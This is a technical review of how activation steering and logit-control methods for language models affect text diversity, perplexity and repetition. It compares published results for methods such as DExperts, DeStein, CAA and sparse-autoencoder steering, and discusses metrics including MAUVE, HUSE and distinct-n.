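LM-Steer on GPT-2 XL nearly fits the case in the sixth row. MMLU fell from 32.1% to 29.7%, while Dist-2 and Dist-3 did not change and perplexity rose by only 8%. Distinct-n would have missed this damage, so both Distinct-n and a benchmark are needed.

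Reporting a single diversity score alongside perplexity often isn't enough to compare two methods. *Generative Frontiers* (2026) argues that comparing them at one setting each is unreliable even when their word entropies are within about 0.3 of each other, because a small difference in entropy can accompany a large difference in perplexity.

*RangeSWA* (2026), which tests ways to generate longer text, sensibly reports perplexity, word entropy and four-word repetition together and, for one model, crosses out any result with very low entropy. A crossed-out result can't count as the best score but stays in the table, so readers can see its low perplexity without mistaking it for success.

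### What MAUVE adds

MAUVE compares a collection of generated text with a collection of human text. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) designed it to detect when a model writes things that people would rarely write, such as loops, and when it fails to write things that people do write.

The calculation has four steps:

1. Convert every text, human and generated, into an embedding. The standard choice is GPT-2 Large.
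2. Group similar embeddings into clusters, and count how many human and generated texts fall into each. This gives two distributions over the clusters, P for human text and Q for generated text.
3. Mix them as R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, and measure how far each one is from the mixture, using KL(Q ‖ R) for the first kind of error and KL(P ‖ R) for the second.
4. Repeat this for many values of λ between 0 and 1, plot exp(−c KL(Q ‖ R)) against exp(−c KL(P ‖ R)), and take the area under the curve. The constant c only sets the scale and is usually 5.

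The result is 1 if the two distributions are the same and approaches 0 as they become more different. Suppose that human texts are spread evenly over four clusters but all the generated texts are in one of them. At λ = 0.5, the two divergences are 0.47 and 0.29, so the point on the curve is about (0.10, 0.23). If the generated texts were spread evenly too, both coordinates would be 1.

On web text from GPT-2 XL, MAUVE was 0.94 for nucleus sampling, 0.88 for sampling without truncation and 0.02 for greedy decoding. Pillutla and colleagues also built a decoder to produce bad text with the perplexity of human text. It picked the first 15% of the tokens at random and then chose the rest to match human perplexity as closely as possible. The perplexity came within 0.05 of the human value, but the text was nonsense and its MAUVE score was 0.06.

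In a test of MAUVE, people compared texts from eight combinations of model size and decoding method. MAUVE's ranking correlated at 0.95 with their judgements of how human-like the text was, against 0.81 for perplexity, 0.74 for distinct-4 and 0.60 for self-BLEU. Eight combinations are few, and none involved controlling an attribute, but the result suggests that MAUVE is a better general check on quality than the other three measures.

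Comparing controlled text with ordinary human text can overstate the damage from control, because it counts the intended change as an error. Text steered to be cheerful, for example, should differ from ordinary text. The human texts used for comparison therefore need to have the wanted attribute too.

MAUVE can also miss a loss of diversity within each prompt. Suppose a researcher collects one continuation for each of 5,000 prompts and gets a score of 0.94. If the model returned the same continuation on 24 further runs of each prompt, every cluster would contain 25 times as many generated texts. Each cluster's share of the generated texts would stay the same, and so would the score, apart from small changes in how the texts cluster. Self-BLEU between the continuations of each prompt would reveal the repetition.

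Jiang, Chen and colleagues found that MAUVE detected the collapse of a collection into copies of one text, but that its response to other damage depended on the embedding they used. They propose an alternative, Kernel Text Discrepancy, which compares every text with every other one instead of sorting them into clusters.

Rare failures need a separate count because they have little effect on the expected squared discrepancy. If a share ε of the output is faulty and the rest matches human text, this value is ε² times what it would be if all the output were faulty. When 5% of texts contain a loop, it is only 1/400 of what it would be if every text looped. That could easily be too small to distinguish from noise, although users would notice one broken answer in 20, so the benchmark also reports duplicates and repeated four-token sequences.

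### What human judges add

People can tell whether an unusual sentence is inventive or broken, which neither perplexity nor distinct-n can measure. Human evaluation is therefore most useful when perplexity rises and diversity stays level.

Since ratings of single texts don't capture diversity, Holtzman and colleagues used HUSE, a score that combines human ratings with the model's probabilities. For each decoding method, 20 people rated how typical each of 200 texts was. A simple classifier then used only each text's rating and probability to predict whether it was human or generated. HUSE is close to 1 if the classifier fails and close to 0 if it succeeds.

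Nucleus sampling scored 0.97 on HUSE. Sampling from the 40 most likely tokens at a temperature of 0.7 scored 0.08, because output that is always very probable is easy to recognise even when people find it acceptable. The zero probabilities that truncation creates are a problem for HUSE, so the team mixed some of the untruncated distribution back in before scoring. Methods such as GeDi and DExperts also truncate and would need the same correction.

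A simpler approach is to show judges ten continuations of the same prompt from the controlled model and ten from the baseline, unlabeled and in random order, and ask how many different ideas each set contains. Judges would find only one idea in the ten cheerful continuations about the new library, that visitors liked the reading room and the staff.

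## Whether comparable measurements exist for activation steering

Comparable measurements exist for activation steering. Several studies report distinct-n or repetition within each text, and one follows nearly the same protocol as Liu and colleagues and includes DExperts. But there is much less evidence on whether repeated steered samples become more alike.

### PPLM and LM-Steer

PPLM provides some of the oldest figures. At each step, a small discriminator estimates from the model's hidden states whether the text will have the wanted attribute. PPLM computes the gradient of that estimate, which is the direction in which a small change to the stored hidden states would raise it fastest. It moves the hidden states a short way in that direction and repeats this a few times. Before picking a token, it mixes the edited model's probabilities with the original ones:

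p' ∝ p_edited^g · p^(1−g)

Here g is a number between 0 and 1. This last step works on probabilities, so PPLM isn't purely an activation method.

When Liu and colleagues used PPLM to make GPT-2's text more positive, its output had a perplexity of 142.11, against 29.28 for GPT-2 without control. Dist-3 was 0.85 with PPLM and 0.84 without it, so distinct-n did not reflect the damage. PPLM also had little effect on sentiment. About 53% of its continuations of neutral prompts were positive, compared with 50% for GPT-2. DExperts reached 94% with a perplexity of 46. But PPLM is a poor stand-in for current steering methods, most of which add a vector computed in advance.

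LM-Steer lies between the two families, because its logits can be written in two ways:

h · (e(x) − ε W e(x)) = (h − ε Wᵀh) · e(x)

LM-Steer changes the token embeddings e(x), but a corresponding change to the final hidden state h instead would give exactly the same probabilities. The drops in Dist-3 that *UniDetox* reports for LM-Steer could therefore count as evidence about either embedding-editing methods or activation steering.

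Ordinary steering is also a form of logit control when it adds the vector c v to the final hidden state, because this adds c v · e(x) to the logit of each token x. This logit bias is fixed, so the earlier formulas for entropy and divergence apply to it.

Most models rescale the hidden state h to a standard length before computing the logits, so adding a vector to h can also shrink the original logits. Suppose that h and the added vector both have a length of 10 and are at right angles. Their sum has a length of 14.1, and rescaling it to 10 multiplies the original logits by 0.71, as if the temperature had risen from 1 to 1.41. If the added vector has a length of 30, the factor is 0.32.

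As the steering vector grows, the context matters less, and the model eventually draws every token from almost the same distribution. With a fixed logit bias, the highest-scoring tokens eventually take all the probability. With rescaling, the logits stay finite and some entropy remains, so very strong steering could produce a small vocabulary in a changing order, without the exact loops that many detectors are designed to find. This calculation applies only when the vector is added at the end of the network. When it is added earlier, the remaining layers can amplify it, cancel it or turn it into something else, so researchers have to measure the effect.

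### A direct comparison on GPT-2

In *DESTEIN*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) compared their steering method with DExperts on GPT-2 Large. To build the steering vectors, they sampled 10,000 texts from the model, took the 500 most toxic and had GPT-4 rewrite them politely. Each attention head's vector is the average difference between its outputs on the polite and toxic texts, computed from only 20 pairs. DeStein adds these vectors during generation, giving more weight to heads whose outputs separate polite from toxic text well.

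The test used 5,000 toxic and 5,000 non-toxic prompts, with 25 continuations per prompt. The table also includes Self-Detoxify, another activation method, which uses a toxic instruction to find the direction to steer away from. "Toxic" is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation.

| Method | Toxic | Perplexity | Dist-1 | Dist-2 | Dist-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no control | 56.7% | 27.25 | 0.588 | 0.856 | 0.850 |
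| DExperts | 8.9% | 74.45 | 0.618 | 0.849 | 0.834 |
| Self-Detoxify | 23.5% | 40.69 | 0.584 | 0.868 | 0.862 |
| DeStein | 6.1% | 37.81 | 0.574 | 0.860 | 0.860 |

The scores for uncontrolled GPT-2 almost match those of Liu and colleagues, so Li and colleagues probably also pooled the 25 continuations of each prompt. If so, their scores are useful evidence about diversity across samples. If each pool has about 375 words, DeStein lowered Dist-1 by about five distinct words out of 220. Dist-2 and Dist-3 rose slightly.

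DeStein scores better than DExperts on toxicity, perplexity and Dist-3, but its higher Dist-3 is weak evidence that it repeats less, because a small difference in length could explain it. If GPT-2's continuations averaged 15 words and all three methods repeated the same share of their trigrams, average lengths of 13.3 words for DExperts and 16.2 for DeStein would produce their published Dist-3 scores. The higher Dist-1 for DExperts is also consistent with shorter text.

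The gap in perplexity is much larger, but the DExperts baseline looks unusually high. Its perplexity on the non-toxic prompts alone was 67.01, about twice the 32.41 that Liu and colleagues measured for DExperts with large experts. Differences in scoring can't explain this, because the two teams' figures for uncontrolled GPT-2 on non-toxic prompts were almost the same, at 24.94 and 25.45.

Li and colleagues may have run DExperts at a stronger setting than the original experiment. In their test, it cut the share of non-toxic prompts with a toxic continuation by 93%, compared with 75% in the original. They ran DExperts at only one strength, which they don't state, but they varied the strength of their own method on 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic prompts. Here "toxicity" is the highest toxicity score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over prompts.

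| DeStein strength | Toxicity | Perplexity | Dist-1 | Dist-2 | Dist-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.426 | 26.97 | 0.584 | 0.857 | 0.854 |
| 0.3 | 0.270 | 32.11 | 0.576 | 0.857 | 0.857 |
| 0.4 | 0.203 | 39.41 | 0.569 | 0.858 | 0.860 |
| 0.6 | 0.107 | 66.36 | 0.557 | 0.859 | 0.864 |

DExperts also had a toxicity of 0.270 in the main test, so the second row allows a rough comparison at equal toxicity. DeStein's perplexity in that row is less than half that of DExperts, and its Dist-3 is 0.023 higher. The prompts differ, but half the prompts in each set are toxic, and DeStein's scores on the small set at 0.4 are close to its scores on the large one. The main doubt is still whether DExperts would do better with other settings.

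As DeStein's steering strength increases, perplexity more than doubles, Dist-1 falls by about 5%, and Dist-3 rises. Slightly longer text with a slightly smaller vocabulary would produce this pattern. The continuations are probably too short to show loops, since Li and colleagues followed Liu and colleagues' procedure, which limits continuations to 20 tokens.

Where the steering vector is added can matter more than how strong it is. When Li and colleagues moved the intervention from the attention heads to the feed-forward parts of each layer, perplexity rose from 39 to 148 and the text became more toxic. Dist-3 also rose, to 0.868, so ranking by distinct-n would have made the worst version of the method look the most diverse.

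DeStein's results on five larger models, with up to 13 billion parameters, are similar. Dist-3 rose slightly on all five, while perplexity rose by 19% to 106%. On the largest, LLaMA2-13B, MMLU accuracy fell from 55.7% to 53.0%. The diversity tests on these models did not include DExperts or any other logit control, so the direct comparison covers only GPT-2 Large.

### Eight steering methods on four newer models

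Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, compared their method, COBRAS, with seven other activation methods on 500 toxic prompts. COBRAS changes the direction of the hidden state but keeps its length fixed. It moves the state towards examples of wanted behaviour and away from examples of unwanted behaviour, giving more weight to examples close to the current state.

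The table shows the largest changes, along with COBRAS on Falcon-7B. Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) adds the average difference in activations between two sets of examples. SphericalSteer rotates the hidden state, and RepE adds a direction that represents the attribute. Toxicity is the average score from an automatic classifier.

| Model | Method | Toxicity | Perplexity | Dist-1 | Dist-2 | Dist-3 |
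|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | No control | 0.255 | 15.4 | 0.807 | 0.946 | 0.970 |
| Falcon-7B | CAA | 0.076 | 75.6 | 0.638 | 0.852 | 0.924 |
| Falcon-7B | SphericalSteer | 0.147 | 21.5 | 0.765 | 0.924 | 0.954 |
| Falcon-7B | COBRAS | 0.138 | 15.3 | 0.793 | 0.942 | 0.968 |
| Mistral-7B | No control | 0.207 | 18.5 | 0.905 | 0.990 | 0.997 |
| Mistral-7B | RepE | 0.218 | 76.1 | 0.776 | 0.969 | 0.994 |
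| Qwen2.5-7B | No control | 0.194 | 22.2 | 0.906 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CAA | 0.119 | 28.2 | 0.879 | 0.982 | 0.991 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SphericalSteer | 0.129 | 68.5 | 0.844 | 0.942 | 0.948 |

Most of the other combinations barely changed the scores. On Llama 3.1 8B, no method lowered Dist-1 by more than 0.01. CAA, which did the most damage on Falcon, hardly affected diversity on Mistral. A method's score on one model therefore does not reliably predict its score on another.

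RepE on Mistral is the clearest failure, because it damaged the text without making it less toxic. CAA on Falcon reduced toxicity more than any other method, but it also badly damaged the text. Measuring perplexity would have revealed the damage in both cases, and in SphericalSteer on Qwen. In this experiment, the three largest rises in perplexity came with three of the largest losses of diversity, so distinct-n mainly helps to show what kind of damage occurred.

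CAA and SphericalSteer seem to cause different kinds of damage. With CAA on Falcon, Dist-1 fell by 0.17, Dist-2 by 0.09 and Dist-3 by 0.05, which suggests a narrower vocabulary more than repeated phrases. With SphericalSteer on Qwen, Dist-2 and Dist-3 both fell by 0.047. Dalili and colleagues give a response a score of zero if it has fewer than n words. If 4.7% of the responses were empty and the rest were as varied as before, Dist-2 and Dist-3 would exactly match the published values. A similar share of texts repeating the same few words over and over would have nearly the same effect, so the drop doesn't establish that SphericalSteer made normal answers less varied.

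Dalili and colleagues score each response separately and average the results, so their scores don't measure whether different responses to the same prompt became more alike. They also used a repetition penalty of 1.1, which may have hidden some repetition.

A few methods happened to reach similar levels of control. On Mistral, COBRAS, SphericalSteer and ODESteer all reduced toxicity to about 0.10, with Dist-2 scores between 0.990 and 0.993. On Falcon, COBRAS and SphericalSteer reduced toxicity to 0.138 and 0.147, and COBRAS kept more diversity and had lower perplexity. These comparisons between activation-steering methods are fair, although COBRAS's developers ran them. The experiment did not include a logit-control method.

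### Repetition that a loop detector missed

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on repetition. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's hidden state into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has a direction, and adding a multiple c of that direction to the hidden state steers the model towards the feature if c is positive and away if c is negative.

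Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured damage to the text in three ways:

- **A loop detector** flags a text if one word occurs at least six times in a row, if one character occurs at least 21 times in a row, or if the whole text is shorter than 20 characters.
- **The diversity ratio** is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, averaged over the steered texts and then divided by the same average for unsteered texts. In other words, it compares Dist-1 for single texts.
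- **An intact text** repeats no run of five words, and more than 60% of its words are different.

One experiment steered Qwen3-1.7B using a feature linked to disclaimers such as "I don't have personal thoughts". The model answered eight questions about its identity, such as "Are you sentient?", 12 times each. At a strength of +500, the loop detector flagged none of the 96 answers, but the diversity ratio was 0.46 and only 12 answers were intact, compared with 89 without steering. Most of the steered answers repeated phrases about pondering the nature of thought. The detector missed this repetition because the sentences were grammatical and no single word occurred six times in a row.

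The next table gives results for three models. The Gemma feature is also linked to disclaimers, and the Llama feature to descriptions of what AI can do. The steering strengths aren't comparable between models because their hidden states differ greatly in length.

| Model | Strength | Diversity ratio | Intact | Flagged by the loop detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | −1000 | 0.58 | 29% | 10% |
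| Qwen3-1.7B | −500 | 0.94 | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +500 | 0.46 | 13% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +1000 | 0.16 | 0% | 2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | −400 | 0.36 | 0% | 14% |
| Gemma-2-2B | −200 | 0.98 | 89% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | +200 | 0.89 | 44% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | +400 | 0.51 | 0% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, practical prompts | +10 | 1.09 | 83% | 0% |

Steering doesn't always cause repetition. Diversity stayed at or close to its normal level for Qwen at −500, Gemma at −200 and Llama at +10. The Gemma and Llama settings also changed the output substantially. On Qwen, steering at the same strength lowered the diversity ratio by 6% in one direction and 54% in the other, so a test in only one direction could be badly misleading.

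The diversity ratio also misses some problems. When the researchers steered Qwen away from three unrelated features at once, the loop detector flagged 54% of the texts, but the diversity ratio was 1.17, possibly because the detector also flags very short texts, which have little room to repeat a word. The two measures therefore need to be read together, along with text length.

### Random directions

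Steering along a random direction can show whether the damage comes from the feature or just from disturbing the hidden state. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tried 50 random directions on Qwen and generated 2,400 texts. The random vectors made the hidden state about 1.58 times as long, compared with 1.57 times for a feature linked to philosophy of mind. The diversity ratio was 0.65 in both cases, so by this measure steering with the feature reduced diversity no more than a random disturbance of about the same size.

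On Llama, the direction of the steering vector mattered much more. With vectors of equal length and three practical prompts, such as a request for a soup recipe, pushing the model away from its main feature lowered the diversity ratio to 0.27, while random directions lowered it only to 0.90. Reversing the vectors, which pushed the model toward the feature, gave ratios of 0.79 for the feature and 0.94 for random vectors.

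The Llama result fits Ferrara's argument about random vectors. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen matched the vectors' length but not their effect on the next-token probabilities, so the feature may have done more damage partly because it changed those probabilities more.

### Perplexity under steering

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also tested whether perplexity could detect the damage. They calculated the average negative log-probability of each steered text under the unsteered model, which is the logarithm of perplexity. Before generating the texts, they decided to count a setting as coherent if this value stayed below twice its baseline and the loop detector flagged fewer than 10% of texts.

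One Qwen feature passed both tests even though the steered text was nonsense. The text was mostly the words of a disclaimer separated by commas, and only 9% of its words were distinct, compared with 62% without steering. Its average negative log-probability was 0.41 (a perplexity of about 1.5), against a baseline of 0.33 (about 1.4). The loop detector missed the repetition because other tokens came between the repeated words.

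Text steered with the disclaimer feature at +500 failed the perplexity test, with perplexity 6.8 times its baseline. The researchers see this as a flaw in using perplexity, because the test rejected a real change of style but passed junk. However, most of the text at that setting also repeated phrases, so the rejection was partly justified. Steered text can be both repetitive, which lowers perplexity, and improbable under the original model, which raises it, so the result depends on which effect is stronger.

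Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) also found, in *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, that perplexity captures little of how steering changes a text. They steered three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters with CAA, using 11 sets of questions about behaviours such as seeking wealth. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 on 15 qualities, including repetition, formality and use of evidence.

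Ratings changed significantly in 424 of the 495 combinations of model, question set and quality. Repetition increased in 61% of the tests that measured it, or about 20 of 33, mostly on Qwen and Gemma. Ambiguity increased in 94% of its tests and contradiction in 91%. The correlation between perplexity and the rating for any quality was at most 0.38.

These ratings cover problems that distinct-n can't detect, such as self-contradiction, but they are less precise because the scale has only three points and the judge's agreement with a human annotator was only moderate for most qualities. All the answers came from greedy decoding, which tends to cause repetition, so the increase could be smaller with sampling.

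Repetition was also the hardest change to reverse. Adarsh and colleagues added a second vector to bring one quality back to its original level, which worked in 78% of cases overall but only 48% for repetition. They had too few repetitive answers from the unsteered models to build a clean repetition vector, so they used steered answers, which may have mixed repetition with the behaviour they were steering. Even when the correction worked, 16% of the 484 answers checked by hand contained repetition.

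### Are repeated samples more alike?

DeStein's pooled scores are the best evidence on this question, and they show only a small loss of vocabulary. But they come from very short texts and combine repetition within a continuation with overlap between continuations. Self-BLEU would measure the overlap separately, but Li and colleagues, Dalili and colleagues, and Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen do not report it. Sargood and colleagues report it for steered text, but their models generate a whole passage at once.

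The sparse-autoencoder results suggest why a separate measure matters. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered Llama at +10, at least one word from a list that included "brain" and "consciousness" appeared in 80% of the soup recipes, 60% of the explanations of car engines and 50% of the instructions for changing a tyre. Without steering, none of these texts contained such a word. With steering, texts on unrelated subjects shared vocabulary, while the diversity within each text rose slightly.

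On Gemma, steering at −200 raised the share of answers written as a collective "we" from 6% to 100%. The diversity ratio was 0.98, so it did not reflect that all 36 answers now used the same voice. However, 97% of the unsteered answers had shared a different feature, a disclaimer, so it isn't clear whether steering made the answers more alike overall.

Self-BLEU could help settle this without generating new text. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen have released all their samples, with 12 answers per prompt at many of the settings, so each of those answers can be compared with the other 11, with steering on and off.

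Longer texts would better test both kinds of damage. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered a 32-billion-parameter model to write stories with more or fewer changes in relationships between characters. They generated 100 stories at each strength in each direction, all from the prompt "Write a long story", and another 100 with a random vector. They kept stories that were broken or cut short, so the averages include failures.

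At higher strengths, the steering changed the share of social events as intended but reduced quality somewhat. Jung and colleagues designed the experiment to study how models anticipate events in a story, but it is almost ideal for measuring cross-sample diversity. The 100 stories share one prompt and are long enough to contain loops, and the random vector provides a control.

### Can the two families be ranked?

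No study here supports a general ranking of activation steering and logit control at the same level of control. The studies' designs have little in common, as the table shows.

| Study | Decoding | Text scored together | Logit control included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Nucleus sampling | Probably 25 continuations of a prompt | GeDi, DExperts |
| Dalili and colleagues | Sampling with a repetition penalty | One response | None |
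| Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen | Repeated samples | One response | None |
| Adarsh and colleagues | Greedy | One response, rated by a model | None |

DeStein's comparison with DExperts is the closest to a comparable measurement, and it favours steering. At roughly equal toxicity, DeStein's perplexity is much lower. But this result comes from one old model, one attribute and a DExperts baseline that did much worse than in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The difference in diversity is small enough that text length could explain it. In the earlier sentiment test, PPLM did worse than DExperts on both control and perplexity, so which family does better depends on the methods chosen to represent each.

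Diversity also varies widely among activation steering methods. On Falcon-7B, Dist-1 ranged from 0.638 to 0.810 across the eight steering methods, while DExperts and DeStein differed by only 0.044 on GPT-2. The choice of vector, layer and strength probably matters more to a developer than whether the method acts on hidden states or logits.
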